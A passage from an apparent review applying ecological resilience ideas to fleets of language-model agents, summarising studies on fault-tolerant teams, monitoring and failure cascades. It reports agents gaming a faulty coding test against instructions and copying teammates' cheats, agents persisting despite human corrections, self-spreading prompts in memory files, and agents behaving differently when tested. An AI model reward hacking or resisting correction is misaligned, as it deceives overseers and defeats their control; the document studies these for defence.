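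Although Zhou and colleagues call their score resilience, it measures robustness. The errors never stop, so recovery time cannot be measured, and the roles and links stay fixed, so the team cannot reorganise. An agent that gives a random answer in one round can correct itself in the next, but the score does not distinguish it from an agent that was never wrong. Because the score is divided by undisturbed accuracy, a team that is right 30% of the time at every error rate gets a perfect score of 1. The score therefore means little unless the accuracy is reported with it.

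### Teams that replace their faulty members

In *MA-Mesh*, Lee, Kim and Woo (2026) tested whether a team of agents can repair itself. They stopped agents at random, scrambled the words of their instructions, scrambled the messages between them, or did all three. In MA-Mesh, a monitoring program called a proxy sits between each agent and the rest of the team. The proxy checks the agent's work against the requirements of its role and makes the agent try again if the work falls short. If the agent stops responding or keeps failing the check, a separate manager agent creates a replacement with a refined description of the role.

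The table shows the accuracy of MA-Mesh and C+I on web-development tasks. C+I is an earlier system that adds agents to challenge and inspect the others' work.

| Disturbance | MA-Mesh | C+I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.7% | 45.3% |
| Stopped agents | 54.0% | 5.7% |
| Scrambled instructions | 53.1% | 12.5% |
| Scrambled messages | 54.1% | 14.0% |
| All three | 49.8% | 0% |

Lee and colleagues then removed parts of the system, which separates withstanding faults from repairing them more clearly than most experiments do. Without the proxies, the same team scored 46.1% when undisturbed and 0% under all three disturbances, so it had almost no robustness. Restoring only the checks by other agents raised the disturbed score to 4.1%, and restoring only the replacement of agents raised it to 17.6%. Restoring both raised it to 49.8%, so the team needed to detect the fault and also to have another agent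 take over.

These results depend on a repair system that always works. On a second set of software tasks, MA-Mesh performed as well with 60% of agents stopped as with 20%, because a replacement was always available. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the proxies and the manager never fail. A similar assumption failed during the AWS outage, when Redshift tried to replace faulty machines but EC2 could not start new ones.

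Scrambled text is also easier to spot than a convincing mistake. On the two sets of software tasks, the proxies identified 75% and 82% of the agents affected by scrambled messages, but only 60% and 56% of those affected by deliberately misleading output. The workers and proxies ran on the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, so they may have shared some errors. Giving only the proxies a different, stronger model raised accuracy under scrambled messages from 68% to 79% or 86%, depending on the model. The test cannot separate the effect of using a stronger model from the effect of using a different one.

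Another approach monitors how work moves through the team rather than checking its content. In *DIG to Heal*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026) record which agent handles each piece of work and look for patterns such as a piece that no agent has received, a task that two agents have done, or a final answer submitted before all the parts are ready. The system then sends a reminder or redirects the work.

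In teams of four to six agents, this reduced the final error in nine of ten settings. The largest reduction was 83%, from 0.100 to 0.017, but with ten runs each and widely scattered results, that difference could be due to chance. When the same team had twice as much work, the error fell by only 9%. Repairs also slowed the work in eight of the ten settings.

The system detected more failures in all ten, mainly because the repaired teams kept working where the others gave up or submitted incomplete answers. An operator who judged these teams by their number of alarms would have ranked the better ones lower.

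### Equal success at unequal cost

MA-Mesh's accuracy scores count a task as a success however much effort the recovery took. *Resilience Matters for Embodied Agents System* (2026) measures that effort in simulated homes, where agents find, carry and arrange objects. It compares ten methods of controlling such agents on 400 household tasks, using three measures based on Woods's concepts:

- **Recovery cost** is the extra planning, movement and risk between the moment a run goes off course and its return to acceptable progress, relative to the work that remained.
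- **Instability** is how much an agent's progress fluctuates in response to a small change in its instructions or surroundings.
- **Stress capacity** is the highest level of stress, on a scale from 0 to 1, at which a combined score for progress, recovery, stability and safety stays acceptable.

Woods's remaining concept, the ability to keep adapting over the long term, is missing because short tasks cannot reveal it.

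| Method | Success rate | Recovery cost | Instability | Stress capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 56.3% | 57.3 | 0.299 | 0.66 |
| CoPAL | 55.8% | 11.9 | 0.302 | 0.85 |
| InnerMono | 49.5% | 43.5 | 0.149 | 0.53 |
| AgentEvolver | 48.8% | 19.2 | 0.264 | 0.21 |
| ReAct | 38.5% | 6.5 | 0.239 | 0.50 |

Reflexion and CoPAL succeed almost equally often and are about equally stable, but Reflexion uses 4.8 times as many resources to recover. AgentEvolver needs few resources to recover but tolerates the least stress of the ten methods. Across the ten, the rank correlations between the three measures are between about 0 and 0.15, so a method's rank on one measure is almost no help in predicting its rank on another. Ten methods are too few to rule out a moderate link, but stress capacity is calculated partly from the other two measures, which should have pushed the correlations away from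 zero.

A method can have a low recovery cost because it gives up on difficult cases, where recovery costs are high. ReAct has the lowest recovery cost, but it also fails more often than most of the other methods. Improving one measure can also worsen another. A change that helped agents cope with heavy stress raised task completion from 83% to 92% but nearly tripled the recovery cost.

The benchmark tests small agent systems in one kind of simulated environment, so it cannot show whether the measures also diverge in a fleet of hundreds. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) found a similar hidden effect in single agents doing office and software tasks. The study removed information from the agents' inputs, added irrelevant material or inserted errors. In a closer study of one model, Hunyuan-3-High, successful disturbed runs used 73% more tokens (the units of text that a model processes)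 on average than undisturbed ones. The median hardly changed, because a few very long runs caused most of the increase. An operator who tracked only the success rate and median token use would have missed the increase.

A model's score on undisturbed tasks was also a poor guide to how well it handled disturbances. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64% on one set of undisturbed tasks, but disturbances reduced Hunyuan's score by 16% and Qwen's by 43%. Xu and colleagues also examined 30 disturbed runs, across 13 tasks, in which a third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, failed a task it had completed without the disturbance. It rarely questioned the altered information and often used it in later steps without checking it. In a team, other agents would have received that information as finished work.

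## Cheating that spreads through networks of agents

Agents can often spot a teammate's mistake because the work that depends on it fails. Reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, is harder to stop because it looks like success and shows other agents how to succeed in the same way. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments on how it spreads, using six frontier models and 20,111 agents, counting an agent once for each round it worked.

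### A test that honest code fails

Each agent received a programming problem with one wrong answer in its visible test file, so every correct program failed one test. Agents were instructed not to change the tests or write code for particular test inputs, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Agents that followed these instructions could either point out the error or hand in a correct program and accept one failed test. An agent could cheat by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

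Most of the experiments used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then formed teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of the code each member had submitted in the previous round. The record labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" if it did not. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. The likely reason is a sentence in the team instructions explaining that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Of 68 single agents given this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record and without the sentence.

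Once the record showed a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A later experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the record:

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Testing agents one at a time would therefore have greatly overestimated how robust these models are in a team. GPT-4.1 is the clearest example, because it rarely cheated until it saw another agent succeed by cheating.

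### Permission and method

An accepted cheat could influence other agents by suggesting that the team tolerates cheating and by showing them a method that works. Vaid's experiments support both explanations.

To test the first, Vaid showed agents the same cheat with different labels. When the record was marked "accepted", 96% copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater cut this to 68%. The label mattered, but most agents still cheated after reading about the penalty.

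In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. The reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. A rejected cheat still shows how to pass a test that every honest program fails. Vaid did not test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record showed it as accepted. In a test with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. A similar note in the record, above the honest agent's code, made almost no difference.

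### Networks of 256 agents

To see how far cheating would spread, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. In each network, one planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents always submitted honest code, and the other 191 were free to choose whether to cheat. Every agent saw the unlabelled code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round.

On the first problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later, even though a quarter of each network could never cheat. When the planted honest agents also posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12%.

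Agents were also more likely to cheat if a neighbour did (44%, compared with 2% of the rest). But most of the 11% of free agents that cheated in the first round had not seen the planted cheater's code, because its six neighbours made up only 3% of free agents. Seeing honest teammates fail may have led some of them to cheat. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, while almost none did with an empty record. All 12 networks contained a planted cheater, so the network experiment cannot show how much cheating would have developed without one.

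On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated. This problem seems to have gone to four separate networks whose agents had not cheated before, because a network with 191 free agents and four counted rounds adds 764 entries to the total, and four networks would add 3,056. If so, the result shows that a cheat can spread widely on one problem and not at all on another, and that the rise to 30% comes from a single problem. It can't show whether a network recovers once cheating has spread.

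### What a reset removes

Two other experiments did test whether cheating carries over to new work. Agents solved one problem with a record that showed an accepted cheat, then a second with an empty record. When both problems were part of the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had also been empty. When a fresh agent took over the second problem with only the first agent's written notes, 39% cheated, again compared with 32%. With 168 agents in each group, this gap of seven percentage points could easily be due to chance.

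Whether this is hysteresis depends on what counts as the cause. The agents kept cheating after the accepted cheat was gone from the shared record, which fits the definition. But the cheat and the agent's own response to it were still in the conversation, which the model rereads each time it acts. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, also place the spreading state in an agent's context rather than in the model's weights. They distinguish starting a bad strategy, adopting one from another agent and recovering from it. An agent that rarely starts bad strategies may still easily adopt them from other agents.

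Shnaidman (2026), in *Reset Is Not Recovery*, measured this kind of hysteresis directly. A simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a factual question, and the experiment then applied one of several remedies. It tested seven small open models on two sets of questions, for 14 pairs of model and question set. A pair counted as restored if the model's answers after the remedy nearly matched its answers without the pressure.

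| Remedy | Pairs restored |
|---|---|
| Tell the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 of 14 |
| Have the user retract the claim | 2 of 14 |
| Ask the model to check its answer | 3 of 14 |
| Replace the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 of 14 |
| Delete the conversation or the turns containing the pressure | 14 of 14 |

In five badly affected pairs, the pressure still raised the probability of the wrong answer by 0.46 after an instruction to ignore it. Deleting the two strongest pressuring turns reduced the increase to 0.28, and only deleting every such turn brought it to about zero. Adding trusted evidence for the right answer also worked well without any deletion, but someone has to have that evidence. The tests used multiple-choice questions and models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the exact figures may not apply to current agents, but the pattern matches Vaid's result,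 in which replacing the conversation with notes removed most of the effect.

Notes are not always safe, however. Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, used a language model to evolve prompts that made an agent adopt an idea and persuade other agents to spread it. The agents wrote the idea into their memory files, so it survived when the researchers wiped their conversations. The researchers had selected these prompts for their ability to spread, whereas Vaid's agents wrote ordinary notes about their work. A brief warning in an agent's instructions gave almost complete protection. Clearing an agent's conversation but not its files may still reset only part of the agent.

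Replacing the agent may not help either if the new one inherits the whole history, though this depends on the replacement model. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents managed a simulated investment fund with instructions to maximise profit, while messages urged them to favour low emissions. The newer models kept to the profit goal for 30 steps. But when they took over from an older model that had drifted towards low emissions, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned consistently to the original goal. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further.

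### When the source leaves

Vaid's planted cheaters stayed in the networks throughout, so those experiments cannot show whether cheating would have continued without them. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) did remove the source in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, but they studied opinions, not cheating. At each step, one agent learned which of two opinions each of the others held, then chose its own. No agent remembered earlier steps.

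Let m be the share of agents holding the first opinion minus the share holding the second. The probability that an agent chose the first opinion closely followed

P(m) = ½ × [1 + tanh(β(m + h))],

where β is the strength of conformity and h is the model's own bias. If conformity is strong enough and the bias weak enough, the group has two basins of attraction. With β = 2 and h = 0.2, for example, the model favours the first opinion, but the group can also settle with about 94% of agents holding the second. The threshold between the basins is at about 72%. If h is above about 0.27, the second basin disappears and the group always returns to the opinion it favours.

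The experiments showed both outcomes. For one question about gender, 35 stubborn agents shifted a group of 50 agents running Gemma 3 27B, and the group stayed shifted after the stubborn agents left. For a question about renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had only a temporary effect. The first case is a clearer example of hysteresis than Vaid's, because the researchers removed the original cause completely and no agent remembered it. The group's current opinions were enough to maintain the shift. Resetting a single agent would do little, because it would read the majority view and probably adopt it again. In the example with β = 2, an operator would have to change the opinions of about 11 of the 50 agents at once to move the group back across the threshold.

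Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, tested whether cheating outlasts its source. They trained small models to cheat on coding tasks, showed their passing code to an untrained agent, showed that agent's passing code to the next, and so on. When cheats are rare, each step multiplies their share of the passing code by about

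R = k·θ / u,

where k is the number of examples an agent sees, θ is the chance that it cheats if exactly one of them is a cheat, and u is the chance that it passes if none is. R plays the same role as m in the cascade arithmetic. Suppose that k is 5 and θ is 0.1. If agents pass honestly 80% of the time, R is about 0.6 and cheating dies out. If they pass only 40% of the time, R is 1.25 and cheating grows.

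In the experiments, honest solutions generally diluted the cheats across the full set of tasks. On hard tasks, though, cheating persisted in several chains after its source was gone. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents it could grow, as the code gained more persuasive comments justifying the cheat. Honest code never passes on Vaid's problems, so the 94% rate is probably much higher than a fleet would show on ordinary work with sound tests, but closer to what might happen when a test is broken or a task is too hard.

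### Models that copy and models that refuse

Vaid found that every OpenAI model tested cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat, but Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule every time. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where an accepted cheat was in view.

Hu and colleagues found a different order. When models saw ten examples from one of the cheating sources, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated on 85% of tasks, Claude Opus 5 on 17% and GPT-5.5 on 0.4%. The researchers then let models revise their failed attempts after seeing the error messages, and the cheating rates on those tasks were 18%, 44% and 25%, respectively. These rates are not directly comparable with the first set, because they leave out tasks that a model had already passed, honestly or by cheating. Even so, GPT-5.5's low rate on first attempts did not mean that it would rarely cheat after a failure.

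Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can also mean that a model does not know how to carry out the cheat. This is unlikely for Opus 5.5, which understood the problem well enough to report it. The two studies do not contradict each other, because they tested different versions of Claude and different kinds of cheat. Together they show that knowing which company made a model, or how it did on one test, does not reliably predict how it will behave in a team.

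The type of pressure matters too. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose suppliers under an environmental rule that nearly doubled the price. Overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%. When the prompt stated the rule neutrally, Kimi K2.5 complied 93% of the time and Nemotron 3 Super 81%. When the prompt described the rule as optional but mentioned a large fine, Kimi's rate fell to 71% and Nemotron's rose to 100%.

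This is response diversity, as on the Konza Prairie. Agents in a fleet that mixed the two models would be less likely to all break the rule for the same reason. But each of Vaid's networks ran a single model, so nobody knows how much a mixture would slow the spread of cheating. The results with planted honest agents suggest that agents that only refuse to cheat help less than agents that also warn others.

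### Giving one agent responsibility for safety

Agents can also behave worse in a team without copying anyone. In *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026), a manager and eight coders built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 a patient. Meeting both goals was impossible, so the agents had to choose which to favour. The share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for teams running Anthropic's Mythos Preview than for a single agent running the same model. The gap was about 35 points for two other Claude models and at most 5 for the remaining two.

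The researchers attribute much of this to diffusion of responsibility. Each coder worked on one part, so fewer teams tested the complete program, and those that noticed that patients had been missed were less likely to fix the problem. When the researchers accounted for these behaviours, the single agent's average advantage fell from 24 points to 4. Because they observed the behaviours rather than assigning them at random, the drop supports their explanation but does not prove it.

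They then tried several remedies, including a shared chat, a document of safety requirements, and a safety lead (one coder responsible for the whole system, with authority to change any file). They repeated the experiment with a program that recommends news articles, where the safety goal was to avoid misinformation. The table gives average safety scores relative to an ordinary team, in percentage points.

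| Arrangement | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | +24.1 | +12.4 |
| Team with a group chat | +12.5 | +4.3 |
| Team with a safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Team with a safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 |
| Team with both a document and a lead | +31.8 | +8.5 |

Naming a safety lead was enough to close the average gap on the sepsis task, but it hardly helped on the news task. Diffusion of responsibility also explained much less of the gap on the news task. Combining the lead with the document was the most reliable remedy overall. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were told to look for safety problems.

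All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently. Srinivasan and colleagues also did not test what happens when the safety lead fails or sees a teammate's cheat that was accepted. A lead that copied the cheat could do more damage than an ordinary coder, because it has authority over every file.

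## What the cases share, where they differ, and what a fleet monitor should measure

The seven cases differ in scale, speed and material, but each offers some evidence on what withstood the disturbance, what recovered or reorganised, and whether there were warning signs. The table lists the lake and the beehives separately.

| Case | What withstood the shock | What recovered or reorganised | Warning beforehand |
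|---|---|---|---|
| Grasslands in drought | Output changed half as much in plots with many species | On the Konza Prairie, output returned with a different mix of plants | Past steadiness forecast the response to drought at one site |
| Peter Lake | The old food web gave way within three summers | Nobody tested a return | Recovery slowed while the change was under way |
| Ten beehives | All five treated colonies, one of five untreated | Not measured | No usable signal |
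| Gentoo | Little, because the work depended on one person | The network reconnected, but the work stayed slow | A suspension exposed the danger a year earlier |
| Amazon outage | Virtual servers that were already running | Engineers did most of the repairs | None that AWS reported |
| Agents sharing resources | Groups with a reserve | Some groups shrank to fit the supply | Fragile towns recovered more slowly, but nobody tested this before a collapse |
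| Teams with faulty members | Teams facing random errors, more than convincing ones | Teams that could replace a faulty agent | Checks caught scrambled messages more often than misleading ones |
| Cheating in networks | One of six commercial models | Fresh agents with notes, mostly | Tests of lone agents gave little |

### Six predictions

Six predictions about fleets follow from resilience theory. The cases support them to different degrees:

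1. Withstanding a shock and recovering from it can vary separately: strong support.
2. Performance can rise while robustness falls: moderate support, with clear exceptions.
3. Similar members fail together, and abruptly: strong support for "together", weaker for "abruptly".
4. Recovery slows before gradual collapses only: some support in ecology, untested in fleets.
5. Removing the cause of a collapse may not restore the system: strong support.
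6. Too much adaptivity can destroy a good state: weak support.

Evidence from very different systems supports separating the ability to withstand a disturbance from the ability to recover from it. In grasslands, the number of species affected resistance much more consistently than it affected recovery. Reserves and longer reasoning saved fishing agents in different ways, and household agents' ranks on recovery cost and stress capacity were almost unrelated. The main counterexample is CIVA, a simulation in which towns with narrower basins also recovered more slowly, so a common cause can still affect both abilities.

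Robustness also varies with the type of shock. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as single agents on two sets of tasks. Most coped well with failing tools and changed data formats, but many did worse when the researchers merely reworded the instructions. A fleet's score on broken tools is therefore a poor guide to how it will handle an unusual request.

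Gentoo's bug-fixing team became both faster and more fragile, and a cache lets a database serve more requests than it could handle alone. CIVA is a less certain example. When more residents valued power, output per resident rose, but Zhang and colleagues' cooperation score fell from 0.9 to 0.7, and the share of residents in the largest group whose members could all reach one another by message fell from 0.95 to 0.80. But total factory capacity was fixed and towns that valued power had fewer residents, so output per resident could have risen simply because fewer residents shared it.

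The grassland experiments showed that better performance does not have to reduce robustness. Rabanser and colleagues found that reliability rose slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much faster.

Similar agents tend to fail together. Language models share many wrong answers, and identical agents crowded onto the same server. When De Marzo and colleagues gradually added stubborn agents to a group, the group kept its opinion until the number of stubborn agents reached a critical level, then switched abruptly. But every group ran a single model, so the experiment cannot show that similarity caused the abrupt switch. In the simulation of task-sharing agents based on Gentoo, abrupt collapses came from large differences in capacity. In Vaid's networks of identical agents, cheating rose over several rounds.

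Mixing models does not always prevent a shared failure either. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department. It comes from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a chat. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet created an empty file with the list's name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

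The evidence on slowing recovery comes mostly from ecology. In Peter Lake, recovery slowed before the food web finished changing, and theory explains why collapses caused by sudden shocks or chance jumps happen without this warning. In the beehives, though, statistical signs of slowing did not distinguish colonies that died from those that survived. Nobody has yet followed a fleet of language-model agents towards a gradual collapse and measured whether its recovery slowed.

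Many collapses outlasted their causes. Amazon's lease manager stayed overloaded after the database returned, and small models kept giving a wrong answer after the user retracted it. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, two groups facing the same number of stubborn agents could hold opposite opinions, depending on which side had influenced them earlier. This does not happen in every fleet. Groups running Llama 3.1 8B returned to their preferred opinion from every starting point, even on the question on which the Gemma groups had got stuck.

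The claim that too much adaptivity is dangerous rests mainly on Schweitzer's resilience formula and a model fitted to one project. The Amazon outage gives better evidence that frequent change can do harm, because automatic health checks kept removing working capacity and putting it back. Reid and colleagues describe agents that keep adjusting to one another until their shared understanding of a task drifts from what its owner meant. In both cases the harm came from constant change, and neither case shows that having alternatives in reserve weakens a fleet.

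### Links that correct errors and links that spread them

A link between two agents can carry a correction or a mistake. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) models both effects. The model sets a minimum number of links to keep the network accurate and a maximum to limit the spread of mistakes.

To find the minimum, they assume that each agent forms its own answer, reads one answer from each of k neighbours and takes the majority view. If every answer has a 65% chance of being right and the errors are independent, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

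The maximum depends on how many others an agent with a false claim misleads. On average, this number is

R = q·τ·k,

where τ is the average number of times the agent exposes each neighbour to the claim before dropping it, and q is the chance that an exposed neighbour adopts it. A new claim tends to die out if R is below 1. In a fleet of 32 agents with equal numbers of links and τ = 0.12, the results are:

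- If one exposed agent in six adopts the claim, no number of links is too many.
- If one in three adopts it, 16 to 24 links per agent meet both requirements.
- If two in three adopt it, the maximum is 12 links, so no fleet meets both.

Shared models make the problem harder because the calculation of the minimum assumes independent errors. Another study found a correlation of 0.68 between forecasting agents running the same model. At that correlation, 17 opinions are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones, so an agent could read every other member's answer and still fall far short of 90%.

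Niu and colleagues tested the spreading half of the model on six copies of Grok 4.3. On average, a third of the agents that read a false claim adopted it, regardless of how many neighbours each agent had. The average number misled directly by the first agent therefore rose from 0.67 with two neighbours to 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. On the 12 tasks they followed to the end, the share of other agents that adopted the claim rose from 20% with two neighbours to 33% with four, but was no higher with five. This small test supports the direction of the effect but doesn't show where a threshold lies.

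The maximum also assumes that every new link brings extra messages. If each agent instead divides a fixed amount of communication among its neighbours, adding links weakens each one and makes no difference to whether a new claim starts to spread. An operator can therefore limit the volume of messages rather than remove links.

The effect of links also depends on what they carry. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from honest agents slowed the spread of cheating. When Vaid added a line to the shared record saying that the test was known to be wrong, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 86% to 44% for GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% for GPT-5.6 Luna. He recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, so that the record does not spread approval of a cheat.

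### Disturbing a safe copy

An operator can learn the most about a fleet by disturbing a copy of it that has no access to customers or live systems. Reid and colleagues recommend starting with a few agents and a narrow range of permitted actions, then gradually making the test more realistic. The disturbances can include missing agents, corrupted results, late replies and tools that return conflicting results.

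The faults used in a test should resemble those that agents produce themselves. In one of Vaid's experiments, agents copied a cheat written by another agent in 48 of 84 cases, but a cheat written by the experimenters in only 11 of 84. A test that used only artificial faults could greatly underestimate how far a real one would spread.

Each test also needs many repeats. Rabanser and colleagues ran every task five times, with the models' randomness turned down where possible, and agents that could solve a task still often did not solve it every time. If a shock makes 10% of copies collapse, ten runs would miss the problem 35% of the time, and an operator would need 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one collapse.

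An undisturbed copy doing the same work should run alongside. It plays the part of the reference lake in the Peter Lake experiment, and gives even a fast-changing fleet a standard for comparison. For every shock, the operator can then keep three separate records:

- **Depth of drop:** the largest gap in useful output between the disturbed and undisturbed copies.
- **Return time:** how long the disturbed copy takes to come back to within a chosen distance of the other, such as 5%, and stay there.
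- **Workable alternatives:** which other arrangements finish the work to the required standard when the operator withdraws an agent, model, tool or data source.

Suppose the operator withdraws each of 12 agents in turn, and the others finish the work on time in nine of the tests. The fleet can then compensate for 75% of single losses, but it cannot do without any of the three agents whose withdrawal caused a failure. Withdrawing every pair would take 66 more tests and could reveal weaknesses that single losses hide, as in the ring of ten contributors.

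To estimate the basin's width, the operator has to increase the shock until some copies fail to return. Measuring recovery speed after small shocks is not enough, because a shorter timeout can halve the basin without changing the recovery rate. A fleet, like the Konza Prairie, may also regain its output but be less able to recover again, so the operator should check which agents do which work after a recovery, then apply another shock.

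Reid and colleagues point out that the number of possible situations grows very quickly with the number of agents, and that agents keep adapting to one another. Researchers therefore simplify the tests they run on a copy of the fleet, so the results are less certain to hold for the live fleet.

### Watching the live fleet

Operators of a live fleet should give direct measures of its condition priority over statistical warnings. In the bee colony models, the falling number of bees was a simpler warning than any change in variance. An operator can similarly track queue length, spare capacity and the number of agents able to take on more work. If tests have located a threshold, the operator can also track the distance to it. In the retry storm example, a queue of 100 requests is 40 below the threshold, whatever its variance.

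The most direct measure of spreading errors is how many new errors each error causes. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) proposes this number as a system-wide indicator, and an operator could estimate it by planting harmless errors in a copy of the system and tracing them. A risk score calculated from fitted rates is less dependable. Xie and colleagues divide the strength of spread by δ, the rate at which agents drop a false claim. For their centralised team, δ rounds to zero, so a tiny error in estimating it could change the score greatly.

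*CASPIAN* (2026) proposes tracking the pattern of influence instead. At each turn, its method builds a matrix of how strongly each agent influences every other agent and computes the matrix's two largest singular values. The larger value measures the strength of the fleet's main pattern of influence, and the smaller measures the strength of the next strongest pattern. In a busy but healthy fleet, the larger value may be high, but the gap between the two stays wide. At the start of a cascade, the larger value grows and the gap narrows.

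This signal could distinguish a cascade from a busy day, which variance alone cannot do. But using it requires knowing which agents influence which, and agents can influence each other without exchanging messages. For example, the empty contact file in AI Village misled agents that simply came across it.

An operator should also measure how concentrated the work is. Ecologists use the inverse Simpson index to count species by their importance, and the same formula works for agents. If agent i does a share s of the work, the effective number of agents is

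1 / Σsᵢ².

If one of ten agents does 55% of the work and the other nine do 5% each, the effective number of agents is 1 / 0.325, or about 3. The operator can apply the formula to approvals and messages as well as tasks, because an agent that does few tasks may still be the only one that can approve a change.

The index can also count the models in a fleet, but it would overstate their variety because models from different companies share many errors. A better test gives all the models the same difficult inputs and records how often they fail together. The operator should also record shared tools, instructions and data sources, any of which can make different models fail at once.

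### Seven true alarms in 205

Statistical warnings can tell an operator where to look, but their value depends on how rare collapses are. Suppose an operator watches 20 teams for 50 weeks, which makes 1,000 team-weeks, and a team collapses in 1% of them. An alarm detects 70% of the collapses and also sounds in 20% of the weeks without one. The year's alarms are then:

- True alarms: 10 × 0.70 = 7
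- False alarms: 990 × 0.20 = 198
- Share of alarms that are true: 7 / 205 = 3.4%

The alarm also misses three collapses. An operator who stopped a team at every alarm would interrupt 198 healthy weeks to catch seven collapses. The alarm may still be worthwhile if it only triggers a quick check. With 205 alarms for seven collapses, using it is worthwhile if preventing a collapse is worth more than about 29 times the cost of responding to an alarm, assuming a response always prevents the collapse.

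Reducing false alarms would help more than detecting every collapse. With perfect detection and the same rate of false alarms, only 10 of 208 alarms would be true (4.8%). If detection stayed at 70% but false alarms occurred in 2% of quiet weeks instead of 20%, about 7 of 27 alarms would be true (26%).

The operator could also require two different signals to agree before raising an alarm. If both had the original error rates and their errors were independent, about 5 of 45 alarms (11%) would be true, but the pair would miss half the collapses. If their errors were identical, the second signal would add nothing.

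### Monitors with the same weaknesses

Monitors built on language models may well make the same mistakes as the agents they watch. Models used as graders overrate wrong answers that they would also have given. Reid and colleagues add that if developers train agents on a grader's scores, the agents may learn to exploit whatever the grader overlooks.

Asking the agents how confident they are does not solve the problem. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence matches their average success rate better than older models' does. But on GAIA, a test of research and file-handling tasks, newer models were not noticeably better at telling which of their own answers were right, and some were worse.

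An operator can measure how often a monitor misses errors by planting known ones in the work it reviews. The planted errors should include convincing ones from the fleet's own models. Reid and colleagues recommend the same test for human reviewers, who may approve work automatically when they have too much to check. Hidden tests and fixed spending limits are useful additional checks because they do not depend on a language model's judgement.

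### Where the analogy breaks

Agents can have identical model weights, so a single message may mislead them all in the same way. Plants of the same species usually differ at least slightly, and a natural community already has some response diversity. A fleet's operator may have to create that diversity by varying models, instructions or inputs.

An operator can also copy a fleet or reset it to an earlier state, which no ecologist can do with a lake. Copies make it practical to measure a basin's width, and some collapses are easy to reverse with a reset. But a reset does not undo what the agents have done elsewhere. Reid and colleagues point out that an agent's owner cannot alone take back data the agent has sent to another organisation or undo a deal it has agreed with one.

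Unlike plants, agents may recognise a test and behave differently, so a copy of a fleet could look safer in testing than the fleet is in service. Reid and colleagues suggest running the same agents with different instructions, for example telling them that they are in a test, in live use or unmonitored. If their behaviour changed, that would show that they respond to these cues, but if it didn't, they might still recognise a test by other means.

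Finally, operators can redesign a fleet in minutes. This lets them remove a weakness quickly but also makes old measurements unreliable. If the models or rules change every week, a long record covers several different fleets, whereas the Cedar Creek records cover the same plots throughout. Operators should therefore repeat the main tests after every important change.

### The fleet's adaptivity and its operators'

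A fleet may recover only because its operators stepped in, so recovery alone does not show that the fleet can adapt. A monitor should log every human intervention and compare recovery times with and without help. Operators who run several fleets should also test what happens when all the fleets need help at once.

The operators' adaptivity lets people correct a fleet, but the fleet's own adaptivity helps it continue even when it is doing something its operators do not want. For example, if an operator stops a supervising agent, the agents it started may keep running. Reid and colleagues recommend that a stop command should pass automatically to every agent further down the chain. The search for the imaginary contact list in AI Village also continued despite repeated corrections.

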